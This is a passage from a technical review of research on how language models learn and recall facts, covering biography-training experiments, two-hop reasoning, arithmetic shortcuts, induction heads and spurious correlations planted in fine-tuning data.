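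During mixed training, the model first learned the answers to the training questions and then the biographies of the same people. It learned the other people's biographies later, and the answers to questions about them last. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. A larger share of questions in the mix raised test accuracy further.

### Why memorised text does not answer questions

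After training on the biographies alone, the model predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. But by the time it reaches the employer, it has processed the birth date, birth city, university and field of study as well as the name. The 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities make 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so the date and city alone identify more than 99% of them. The model can therefore predict the employer from the earlier sentences as well as from the name, and the training loss does not favor using the name. The two are perfectly confounded, like the stars and moons. A question separates them because it supplies the name without the rest of the biography.

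Allen-Zhu and Li checked which key the model used by training simple, nearly linear classifiers on its internal states. They first tested how early in a biography a classifier could predict the person's employer. In the model trained on single biographies, accuracy was about 2% until just before the employer's name, then jumped to almost 100%. In the model trained on five reworded and reordered biographies, it was almost 100% as soon as the person's name had appeared. A second classifier received only the person's name, and its accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on questions enabled the model to retrieve a fact only if it had already tied that fact to the name.

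Reordering helps because it varies what comes before each attribute. With five random orders, the employer comes first at least once for about 60% of people, and then only the name can predict it. With one random order, this happens for one person in six, which was evidently too few. A shortcut remained when Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled pairs of sentences but always kept the university before the field of study. The model predicted the field much better once it had seen the university.

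### How attention reaches the name

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) removed most of this confounding from the start in *How do language models learn facts?* They repeated the full name in every sentence of each biography, shuffled the sentences, and tested each person's facts with templates the model had not seen for that person. An eight-layer transformer still took a long time to learn to use the name.

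The model first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its loss then stayed for a long time at the level achievable from these statistics alone, and it learned where each person was born only after this plateau. In the first phase, it attended little to the name and more to the words that indicate the type of attribute. This resembles the attention imbalance that Ghosal and colleagues derived for fine-tuning. When the model attends little to the name, little of the error signal reaches it, so the model is slow to associate facts with that name.

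To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained new models with attention patterns copied from an earlier run. With patterns from after the plateau, the new models had no plateau. Patterns from the first thousand steps worked worse than those of an untrained model, so the early focus on attribute type hindered learning of the facts.

When some people appeared much more often than others in the training data, the plateau became shorter, probably because the model could learn where to attend from a few names that appeared often. However, the model learned about rare people more slowly, and it overfit if the imbalance was extreme. Training first on a small group and then on everyone equally avoided much of this trade-off.

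### Co-occurrence and factual association

A model can link a fact to the right name and still be unable to use it for much. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, distinguish knowing that words appear together from knowing the fact that relates them. They invented 20 countries, each with a capital famous for a particular animal. They then fine-tuned existing language models on one of two kinds of text.

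The first kind states each fact directly, in ten different wordings. The second leaves the fact implicit. For example, a passage might assign a different colour to each of three cities and then give the colour of the country's capital. The country appears with all three cities equally often, so co-occurrence counts do not favour the capital. Until a model learns which city is the capital, it can do no better than give the three colours equal probability, for a cross-entropy loss of 1.10.

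To tell the two kinds of knowledge apart, Zhang, Li and Wu compared the probability that models gave the right city after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". Models trained on direct statements strongly preferred the right city to a random one, but gave it nearly the same probability in both sentences. They had learned to produce the city whenever the country and the word "capital" appeared. Models trained on the indirect passages distinguished the two sentences.

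The accuracies of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters show how much this matters:

| Task | Direct statements | Indirect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Name the capital or the animal | 100% | 100% |
| Choose the answer from a list | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Name the city, given its animal | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Compare two cities' animals, for example by speed | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Name the animal of a country's capital | 38.8% | 92.5% |

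A model with 70 billion parameters had the same weakness. It scored 35.0% on the last task after training on direct statements and 91.2% after training on indirect passages. On real facts recently added to Wikipedia, indirect passages raised the smaller model's accuracy on questions that combine several facts from 61.3% to 74.6%, while accuracy on single facts stayed around 98%.

The researchers then located the two kinds of knowledge by undoing the fine-tuning one layer after another. After training on direct statements, accuracy on simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third of the layers, whichever text the model was trained on. After training on indirect passages, accuracy on simple questions also depended on that lowest third.

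This suggested a way to improve training on ordinary text. Once a model has learned the co-occurrence, something like gradient starvation hinders it from learning the factual association. Zhang, Li and Wu therefore trained on the direct statements, reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their original values, and trained again. In the 8-billion-parameter model, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3%, and accuracy on the two-step questions about animals rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. Accuracy on questions about Wikipedia articles rose only slightly, from 30.9% to 33.0%. Training only the lower third from the beginning did not help, presumably because those layers can also learn co-occurrence.

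These experiments establish that correct answers to direct questions are weak evidence of usable knowledge. It is less clear from them why the indirect passages work. To predict the colour, the model has to recall the capital and then its colour, which is practice for two-step questions. A list of candidate cities also resembles a multiple-choice question. The model may even get practice for reversed questions, because the passage mentions the city before the country. The result on negation is harder to attribute to practice, since passages like these don't give the model any practice with negation.

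### Mixing and ordering in pretrained models

The models that failed almost completely on single biographies had never seen a question before fine-tuning, whereas models pretrained on web text have seen many. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about 2023. They tested it on questions about 256 film articles and used 1,720 other film articles, with their questions, for training. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 9.5% of the test questions correctly, or 72.2% when the prompt included the relevant article.

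| Training | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Test articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then training questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| All articles and training questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Training questions mixed with their articles, then test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |

Adding a phase of training on questions alone before the last of these schedules raised the smaller model's score to 48.1%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a model should learn how questions access facts before it learns the facts from complicated documents.

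Two checks support them. Repeating the test articles alongside the questions gave 30.2%, so the usual order does not fail because the model forgets the articles while learning the questions. Giving extra weight to the answer words in the articles did not reproduce the benefit either. The evidence on order itself is more mixed. Accuracy was 38.2% when the three repetitions of each question came before the three repetitions of its article, and 27.2% in the reverse order. When questions and articles alternated, the difference was smaller, with 45.9% for question first and 43.2% for article first. However, alternation blurs the distinction, because a question that follows its article in one round precedes it in the next.

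Mixed training also beats the sequential schedule in more recent models. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) repeated the biography comparison with 10,000 people and three pretrained models, including Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Both schedules used the same biographies and the same questions covering half of the people, and the models learned this material under either schedule. Mixed training still led to accuracy more than 38 percentage points higher on questions about the other half.

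They then tested which parts of a biography each fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model relied on. A linear classifier predicted the person's job from the model's internal state after the model had read either all the text before the job or only the name and the opening of the job sentence. The shorter text gave 81.6% of the full text's accuracy with mixed training and 47.8% with sequential training. Mixed training had therefore made the model rely less on the preceding sentences, which a question does not contain.

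Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues attribute this to the gradients. When statements and questions alternate, the updates for the two forms of a fact pull its internal representation in similar directions. The researchers measured how similar each fact's representations were across the two forms, using a threshold that separated successful from failed recall. After mixed training, 76% of the facts about jobs passed this threshold, compared with 20% after sequential training. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared the representations in a subspace chosen partly to make failed cases differ more than successful ones, so some separation was bound to appear. The test with shortened biographies does not have this problem.

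### Three explanations of the gain

Question-answer data could help by making the model rely less on surface context, by exposing it to more varied phrasings, or by matching the format of the test. Most of the experiments change two or three of these at once. For example, the question "Where was [full name] born?" omits the rest of the biography, adds a new wording, and resembles the test questions.

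#### Surface context

The clearest evidence for the role of context comes from an experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li changed only the biographies. They replaced each pronoun with the person's full name and kept the sentence order and the number of wordings the same. In the models trained on five reworded biographies, this raised the accuracy of predicting the employer right after the first mention of the name from 5.5% to 98.1%. Neither variety nor format can explain the difference, since the number of wordings didn't change and no questions were involved.

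Another of their experiments added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and reordered biographies. The fine-tuning questions were only about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Replacing the celebrities' biographies with ordinary English text did not have this effect. The model had apparently learned from the celebrities that names predict attributes, and it stored the other people's facts accordingly. Mixed training on single biographies gave almost the same accuracy, although in the celebrity experiment the questions came only after pre-training. The two conditions differ in the amount of data and in sentence order, but the similar scores suggest that mixed training works in much the same way, with the people in the training questions serving as the celebrities.

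*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) provides similar evidence. Models first memorised facts by rote, with a single key token or nothing in place of a worded prompt. A second round of training used one ordinary prompt and 50 of the memorised facts for each relation. The models could then recall 50 other facts per relation, even when the prompts were worded differently. Rote memorisation therefore does not in itself prevent this kind of recall. In these experiments, the model had little besides the name from which to predict the answer.

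#### Variety of phrasing

Rewording the biographies without reordering them raised accuracy from 9.7% to 41%, so variety helps, though it may not have to be variety of wording. In *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model on 1,000 biographies and tested it with five wordings of each question. They compared paraphrasing the text with making trivial format changes, such as adding extra spaces or putting quotation marks around it. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that searches for weights where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly.

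| Training on biographies | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| One version | 7.1% |
| One version, with changes of format | 24.3% |
| Three paraphrases | 24.9% |
| One version, with sharpness-aware minimisation | 19.7% |
| One version, with changes of format and sharpness-aware minimisation | 43.2% |

All the models trained for the same number of steps. The format changes helped about as much as the paraphrases, even though they added no new words and left every attribute in its old place. The optimiser achieved much of the same gain with no change to the text. Rewording therefore probably helps partly by discouraging the model from memorising an exact string.

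Varying the wording also has limits. Fine-tuning on questions raised the score to 52.8% for single biographies and 54.5% for paraphrases, which almost eliminated the advantage of paraphrasing. In Zhang, Li and Wu's experiments, ten wordings of each fact were not enough for reasoning. Paraphrases that keep the same words together still contain the same co-occurrences for a model to learn.

#### Match with the test

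Familiarity with the question format cannot explain the advantage of mixed over sequential training, because both schedules contain the same questions. The sequentially trained models answered the training questions almost perfectly but failed on questions about people the training questions did not cover.

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models write documents and questions based on a collection of long stories. They trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on this material and tested it on multiple-choice questions about the stories. Adding questions about medical records to the story documents gave better results than the documents alone. Those questions contain no facts about the stories, so part of the gain must come from learning a more general way of recalling and using facts. Questions about the stories worked better still, so the model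 also learns facts from question-answer data. The training questions were open-ended and their answers included short explanations, so they only partly matched the test.

A model that seems not to know a fact sometimes knows it but does not answer in the expected form. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training Qwen3 models on repeated statements with training them on a mixture of restatements, questions and implications. After training on repeated statements, scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. After training on the mixture, the difference was 3 to 4 points. The mixture contained both questions and restatements, so the comparison does not show which of them narrowed the gap.

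The high scores in the biography experiments are also partly due to format. Zhu, Chen and colleagues point out that Allen-Zhu and Li tested each attribute with the same question template they had used in training. Wording also mattered when Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted a memorised fact, such as a country's capital. Changing only the phrasing of the question shifted how often a model relied on its memory by up to 80 percentage points.

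The comparisons between questions and whole biographies or documents cannot show whether the question form itself helps. A direct test would replace the training questions with equally short statements, such as "The birth city of Anya Briar Forger is Princeton", and keep everything else the same. If the statements worked as well, the benefit would come from isolating the name and the attribute, not from the question form.

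### Where question-answer data fails to help

Training on questions does little for facts outside the question set if it starts only after a model has tied its facts to the wrong context. Later training can also damage what the model already knows. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Attention patterns hardly changed, so the likely cause was interference between facts in the feed-forward layers. Mixing in text about the old people helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The training texts were plain biographies, but questions that introduce new people may well cause the same interference.

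Han and colleagues also found that answers without explanations led to poor accuracy, which may be why earlier work had rated synthetic questions below synthetic documents. Even with explanations, the benefit of questions alone began to level off at 350 million tokens. Using a generator with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion improved accuracy by only 0.1% for questions, compared with an average of 4.5% for documents. With an equal mixture of questions and documents, accuracy kept improving up to 700 million tokens and reached 67.0%, a relative improvement of 2.6% over retrieval, which looks up relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. Han and colleagues estimate that to match retrieval, a 14-billion-parameter model needs 102 times as much synthetic text as original text, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 813 times as much.

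Mixed training, in which a model sees biographies and questions together, can fail under some training objectives. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their experiments with a model similar to BERT, which learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Even with mixed training, it did well on birth dates and fields of study but poorly on most other attributes. A missing word in "Bellevue, WA" is easiest to predict from the other half of the place name, so the model learned that link instead of the one between the place and the person.

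Good scores on direct questions also don't show that a model can combine facts. After training on plain statements about the invented countries, Llama 3 correctly answered every direct question but only 38.8% of the two-step questions. The mixed-training experiments on biographies ask for one attribute at a time, so they don't show whether question-answer data would close that gap.

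## Controlled experiments on copying and multi-step reasoning

The biography experiments test which part of a text a model uses to recall a fact. Similar experiments test which procedure a model learns when it has to copy from its input or combine several pieces of information. A general procedure and a shortcut often fit the same training data, and small changes to the data can determine which one the model learns.

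### Copying by content or by position

An *induction head* is a part of a transformer's attention that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. It lets a model that has read "Anya Forger" once supply the surname when "Anya" appears again. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied when training produces this mechanism instead of a positional shortcut.

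Each training sequence contains $\ell$ filler tokens, a trigger token, an output token, another $\ell$ filler tokens and then the trigger again. The model has to produce the output token. It can find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it, as an induction head does. Because the two stretches of filler are equally long, the answer is always in the middle of the sequence, so the model can also memorise which position to copy from. With $\ell = 3$, for example, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. Both solutions are correct on every training sequence, but only the induction head works on test sequences where the two stretches of filler differ in length.

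The theory covers a transformer with one attention layer, trained by one large gradient step on each of its two weight matrices. An ordinary transformer needs two layers for an induction head, so the researchers gave this one the identity of each token's predecessor as part of its input. After training, the attention weights contain both solutions at different strengths. The positional solution is a list of separate links, such as "from position 9, look at position 5". The link for length $\ell$ has a strength roughly proportional to $q_\ell/\ell$, where $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with that length. Longer sequences count for less because attention starts out evenly spread, which leaves each token a smaller part of the gradient. The induction head works the same way at every length, so its strength is the sum of these terms, divided among the $N$ different trigger tokens.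 The outcome therefore depends on what Kawata and colleagues call the max-sum ratio:

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

A low ratio $R$ means the training data is diverse. Kawata and colleagues proved that the model answers every test sequence correctly if $R$ is below a threshold of order $1/N$, and fails on some if $R$ is above another threshold of the same order. In a model trained with two triggers, the positional link dominated when all training sequences had $\ell = 3$ ($R = 1$), and the induction head dominated when the lengths 3 to 8 were equally common ($R \approx 0.27$).

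Adding longer sequences lowers $R$ more efficiently than just widening the range. Suppose there are ten triggers and the threshold is exactly 1/10. If all lengths from 1 upwards are equally common, the data must include every length up to 12,367, but if the range starts at 10, it can stop at 26.

This diversity helps because the model has to memorise each pair of positions separately. It adds no counterexamples, since the answer stays in the middle of every training sequence. A model that could represent "go halfway back" as a single rule might not benefit in the same way. Kawata and colleagues leave other ways of encoding position to future work.

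In their experiments with the one-layer model, accuracy on the test sequences tended to rise with the maximum length and fall with the number of triggers. In many of the errors, the model copied the token in the middle, as the theory predicts. They also trained a three-layer transformer in the standard way on 32,768 sequences, until it was more than 90% accurate on new sequences of the kind it was trained on. It showed the same trend, with a less sharp transition.

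### Arithmetic without written steps

Training on more varied data does not always lead a model to learn the general procedure. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as "a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b; what is c?" The model had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. All arithmetic was modulo 23, so that every number was a single token.

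In one version of the data, the equations always came in the order of calculation. The model reached 100% accuracy on new problems with up to five steps, the longest in its training data. It scored 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step ones.

To see how the model did this, the researchers used *activation patching*, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from a slightly different problem and measures how much the output changes. When they changed the first number, the effect moved from the end of one step to the end of the next in successively deeper layers, as expected if the model calculates one result after another. When they restricted attention to the six tokens of the current step, the model could no longer solve the problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once attention could reach the previous result.

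When the researchers shuffled the equations in the training data, accuracy on five-step problems was only 37% to 43%, depending on the order of the equations in the test. The errors depended on how many equations subtracted a variable, as in "b=3−a":

| Variables subtracted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, equations in order | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| Accuracy, equations in random order | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

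Random guessing would give about 4%. Lin, Xie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to add up the numbers with their signs. This works for the first example, since 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 is 9. It fails for "b=3−a", because subtracting *a* reverses the signs of the numbers used to compute it. About a quarter of the steps in the training data subtract a variable, so the shortcut is right on roughly 75% of two-step problems, 56% of three-step ones and 32% of five-step ones.

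Activation patching supported this explanation. In a larger, pretrained GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same task, the internal state at a variable's position affected the answer when the problem subtracted that variable, but otherwise only the numbers affected it.

In the copying task, diversity weakened the shortcut but not the induction head. Shuffling the equations instead makes the step-by-step procedure harder, because the model has to find where each variable was defined. The shortcut works as well as before, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The model trained on ordered equations never had to search for definitions, because each variable came from the step before. Its procedure therefore also relied on a regularity in the data, although it carried over to longer problems.

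More data reduced the failure. After further training with 25,000 five-step templates, the pretrained 24-layer GPT-2 scored 35% on shuffled five-step problems with three subtracted variables and 8% on those with four. With 500,000 templates, it scored 81% and 44%. Lin, Xie and colleagues regard this as a slight gain that leaves the basic flaw in place. But a model that only added signed numbers could not score 81% on such problems, so this one had probably learned at least part of the proper calculation.

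### Why knowing two facts is not enough

"When was Barack's wife born?" is a two-hop question. To answer it, a model must combine the fact that Barack's wife is Michelle with the fact that Michelle was born in 1964. The question does not name Michelle, who is called the *bridge entity*. A model can learn both facts and still fail to answer, as Llama 3 did on most two-hop questions after training on plain statements about invented countries.

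Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained an eight-layer GPT-2 from scratch on invented facts. Every fact appeared alone, and some also appeared in two-hop training questions, which combine two facts. The model first memorised its training data. Much later it answered new two-hop questions when both facts had appeared in two-hop training questions, and later still it answered questions whose first fact had appeared only alone. It never learned to answer questions whose second fact had appeared only alone. The researchers then removed some facts from the second position in the training questions but kept them elsewhere. The model failed test questions that needed these facts second, although it could still use them first.

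Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern with a similar model, 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop training questions. Accuracy was 100% on new combinations of practised facts and near chance whenever the second fact was unpractised. They attribute the failures to which layers learn to retrieve each fact. On a two-hop question, the model identifies the bridge entity by layer 5, so the later layers must retrieve the second fact. When the model is trained on a single fact, however, the lower layers retrieve the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only learn to pass it on. Consistent with this, a linear formula predicted the final internal state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

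They then made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that whatever the lower layers learned about a fact was also available in the upper layers. This raised accuracy from near chance to 97% when only the second fact was unpractised, and to 84% when both were. With natural-language questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, the model with shared weights scored 79% and 66% in the same two cases.

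#### The identity bridge

Changing the data can also help. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained models only on single facts. Some facts link a subject *a* to a bridge entity *b*, and others link *b* to an answer *c*. They argue that nothing in such data shows that *b* as an output and *b* as an input are the same thing. Their *identity bridge* adds one short example for each bridge entity, with *b* as both the input and the correct output.

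They analysed a one-layer transformer with evenly spread attention, in which each input token contributes a row of scores for the possible outputs:

| | Output *b* | Output *c* |
|---|---|---|
| **Input *a*** | From the first fact | ? |
| **Input *b*** | From the identity bridge | From the second fact |

Because *a* and *b* share an output, training links *a* to *c*, filling in the missing entry as it filled in Raul's language in the example of Alice and Raul. Lin, Chen and Xu proved that, for data with one relation of each kind, the right answer to every two-hop question gets the highest score with the identity bridge but not without it.

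In this simplest setting, the trained models answered almost all the two-hop questions correctly, although their training data contained none. When the researchers kept only some of the identity examples, accuracy closely matched the proportion kept. But the models had learned a direct association from *a* to *c* without first looking up *b*, which Lin, Chen and Xu call a shortcut. The shortcut works less well when a subject has several possible answers, because the association does not indicate which one the question asks for. As the number of relations per subject rose from one to nine, accuracy fell steadily in GPT-2 and in 12-layer models built like LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma. Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large weights more strongly, recovered much of the lost accuracy in GPT-2.

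In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) tried the identity bridge in a harder setting, using 200 entities with 20 relations each. Their eight-layer model did not learn to answer two-hop questions from single facts and identity examples alone.

They had more success when they kept two-hop questions about practised facts in the training data and also presented every fact a second time in a new format. A placeholder token shifted the fact into the position that the second hop occupies in a two-hop question. Accuracy on questions made entirely of unpractised facts rose from near zero to 100%. Each part of the change was necessary:

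- When only the unpractised facts appeared in the new format, the model did not learn to combine them.
- When only some of the unpractised facts did, the improvement was partial.
- Without two-hop training questions, the model could not combine even the other facts.

The 2026 studies agree with Ye, Yao and colleagues that a model normally can't use a fact as the second hop if it has seen that fact only on its own, but they agree less on why. If the upper layers fail because they never practise looking up a fact, presenting single facts differently should not help much, since the lower layers can still find the answer by themselves. Venuto and Venuto succeeded with such a change, which suggests that this explanation is incomplete, although their main experiment used only a tenth as many facts as Zhang, Wang and colleagues used.

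### Tokens that the model fits too early

The training loss can also affect which procedure a model learns from the same data. In *Learning Is Not A Race*, Yang, Puli and Ranganath (2025) trained a four-layer GPT-NeoX model to copy a letter from the start of a string to its end, after 50 letters of padding. In 80% of the strings, the padding repeated the next letter of the alphabet, so that "g" was followed by a run of "h". In the other 20%, the padding was random. The model can copy the first letter, which always works, or shift a padding letter back by one, which works only when the padding repeats the next letter. The shortcut is easier to find because the model can use any of the 50 padding letters in those strings, while the original letter appears only once before the end.

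The model fitted the easy strings almost immediately. Gradient starvation followed, which allowed the model to memorise the remaining hard strings. It reached perfect training accuracy on both kinds of string and perfect test accuracy on the easy ones. Test accuracy on the hard strings fell as the researchers put more strings into each input, which gave the model more irrelevant letters to memorise from. In the worst runs, accuracy on the hard strings was no better than guessing among 26 letters.

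Yang and colleagues call this *unequal learning* and propose losses that slow it down. A token's margins are here the differences between the score of the correct token $k$ and those of the alternatives $c$. One of the new losses counters the preference of cross-entropy for large margins with a penalty on their variance,

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_c(f_k - f_c),$$

where $f$ stands for the scores and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another penalises the average squared margin. Both make it harder for the model to fit some tokens far ahead of the rest. The researchers also used *warm-up*, which keeps the first gradient steps small.

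| Task | Model | Cross-entropy | Equal learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy five letters past 2,000 letters of padding | 4-layer GPT-NeoX | about 30% | 100% |
| Find the right one of two paths in a graph | GPT-Mini | 28.9% | 65.5% |
| Find the right one of five paths in a graph | GPT-Mini | 0.1% | 11.7% |
| Copy a label within sentences from the Bible | Pretrained GPT-2 | 86.3% | 98.1% |
| Copy a label within sentences from Shakespeare | Pretrained GPT-2 | 70.3% | 76.6% |

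The copying results are good evidence that the loss matters, because both methods used the same data. The model had only 400 training strings. The graph results are weaker than they look. Following a path at random would give the right answer 50% of the time with two paths and 20% with five, so equal learning is only modestly better than chance with two paths and worse than chance with five.

In the graph task, the imbalance is between positions in the answer. Only the first step requires choosing a path, and each later step has a single continuation, which the model quickly learns to follow.

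The method also needs tuning. With the penalty on squared margins, accuracy on the easy strings of the five-letter task ranged from 8% to 78%, depending on the strength of the penalty and the use of warm-up. Warm-up without the penalty gave 24.6%.

### Tests on pretrained models

Toy experiments can show that a given training distribution produces a shortcut, but not how often large pretrained models use one. Their designers choose the available solutions in advance, whereas web text contains a far wider mixture of patterns. Most toy models also start from random weights, so they have to learn skills that a pretrained model already has, such as repeating a word. Finally, these experiments require immediate answers, but large models can often write out intermediate steps.

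Lin, Xie and colleagues told four large models from 2024 to answer three-step arithmetic problems directly: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two, whatever the order of the equations. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. The results were similar for word problems about apples. With the statements in order, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98% with no subtracted variables, 79% with one and 35% with two.

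The shortcut would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only behavioural, because the researchers used activation patching only on the smaller models they had trained themselves. The pattern could also arise because subtracting a variable is harder without writing out intermediate steps. The developers' training data are unknown, so some of the models may have been trained on similar problems.

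For two-hop questions, Lin, Chen and Xu fine-tuned pretrained models on single real-world facts, then tested them with prompts that left out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of", which doesn't mention the author. When a model answered the full question correctly after fine-tuning, it also gave the right city a high probability on the truncated prompt. When it still answered wrongly, that probability had risen only slightly. This is consistent with the models using a direct association between subject and answer. They could form one without added identity examples if pretraining had already taught them to repeat a word. But a model that looked up the author first might respond the same way, because it could guess the missing relation from the rest of the prompt.

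## Experiments that plant a correlation in fine-tuning data

Developers rarely disclose a large model's pretraining data, but anyone who fine-tunes the model controls the data for that stage. Researchers can therefore plant a correlation of known strength and measure how much the model comes to rely on it.

### One token per text

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a popular way to fine-tune large models by training far fewer weights. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, giving $W + BA$. The *rank* is the number of columns in $B$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA trains 8,192 weights at rank 1 and 524,288 at rank 64, while full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million.

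Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, added dates, country names or HTML tags to training texts of one class only. In the simplest test, they added one date to every training text of that class and to every test text of both classes. A model trained with dates in class 0 assigned 24,686 of the 25,000 test texts to class 0, and one trained with dates in class 1 assigned 24,488 to class 1. The base model had split them 14,003 to 10,997.

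One token is a small change to a text, but here it was also a perfect predictor. To study weaker signals, the researchers varied how many texts contained planted tokens. They measured how much more accurate a model was when the tokens accompanied their usual class than on clean texts. With one token in half of the texts, this gap widened as the rank increased. When the tokens made up 10% of each affected text, the trend on film reviews reversed:

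| Model | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic, 22 million weights | 20.1 points | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| OpenELM, 270 million | 18.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| OpenELM, 3 billion | 8.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest that a low rank limits memorisation of a weak signal, while a high rank lets the model learn the real features when the planted tokens dominate. The second half of this explanation is uncertain because they measured reliance as the gap in accuracy between reviews with the tokens and clean reviews. A model that gets 95% of the clean reviews right can gain at most five points from the tokens, however heavily it relies on them. A higher rank may therefore shrink the gap just by improving accuracy on clean reviews. The same problem affects their comparison of training lengths, in which the smallest model's gap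 at rank 1 fell from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000. Adding the tokens to reviews of the wrong class would be a better test.

The trend was also much less consistent on multiple-choice questions, where the gap for the larger OpenELM model rose from 4.6 points at rank 1 to 8.8 at rank 64. Larger models were not reliably protected either, since a Mistral model with 24 billion weights had a gap of 12.3 points on the film reviews. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026) extended the work to images and found that models like CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, resisted planted cues.

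### Which of two features wins

In these tests, a model could rely on either a date or the content of a text. Other experiments in 2026 tested more generally which of two features a model follows when both fit the training data perfectly. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to separate Spanish code from English prose, then gave it Spanish prose and English code, which it sorted by language. They ran the same kind of test on 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, including passive voice, capital letters and lying.

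They gave each feature a single number, its *feature strength*, which works like a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicts how far the classifier will favour one feature over the other on examples where they conflict. For 92% of pairs, strengths fitted to all the other pairs correctly predicted which feature the classifier favoured. Language was among the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) were among the weakest. A lie detector trained on lies that also differ in style from the honest texts will therefore probably learn to detect the style instead of the lying.

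Feature strength resembles the availability that Hermann and colleagues described, but the researchers calculated it from the outcomes of contests, so it summarises the preferences without explaining them. Feature strength also depends on the training method. For linear classifiers applied to the model's internal states, a feature's strength closely followed how much the feature changed those states on average, but this relation was much weaker for fine-tuning.

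### Supervised and preference training

Developers fine-tune models to write better answers as well as to classify. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce a given answer. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. KTO, a related method, learns from single answers marked as good or bad.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained three Llama models with each method. They planted a regularity in either 10% or 90% of the training data and tested the models on a wider range of problems. These are some of the average accuracies at 10% and 90%:

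| Task and planted regularity | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a document: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a document: the answer comes late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
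| Questions on a document: the correct response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are often more robust in mathematics, and that supervised fine-tuning is often more robust in questions about documents. But most of these differences are already present at 10%, so they are weak evidence about shortcuts. The change from 10% to 90% is more informative, and it was small under every method for planted words and dates. That is unsurprising, because an answer with an unnecessary date can still be correct.

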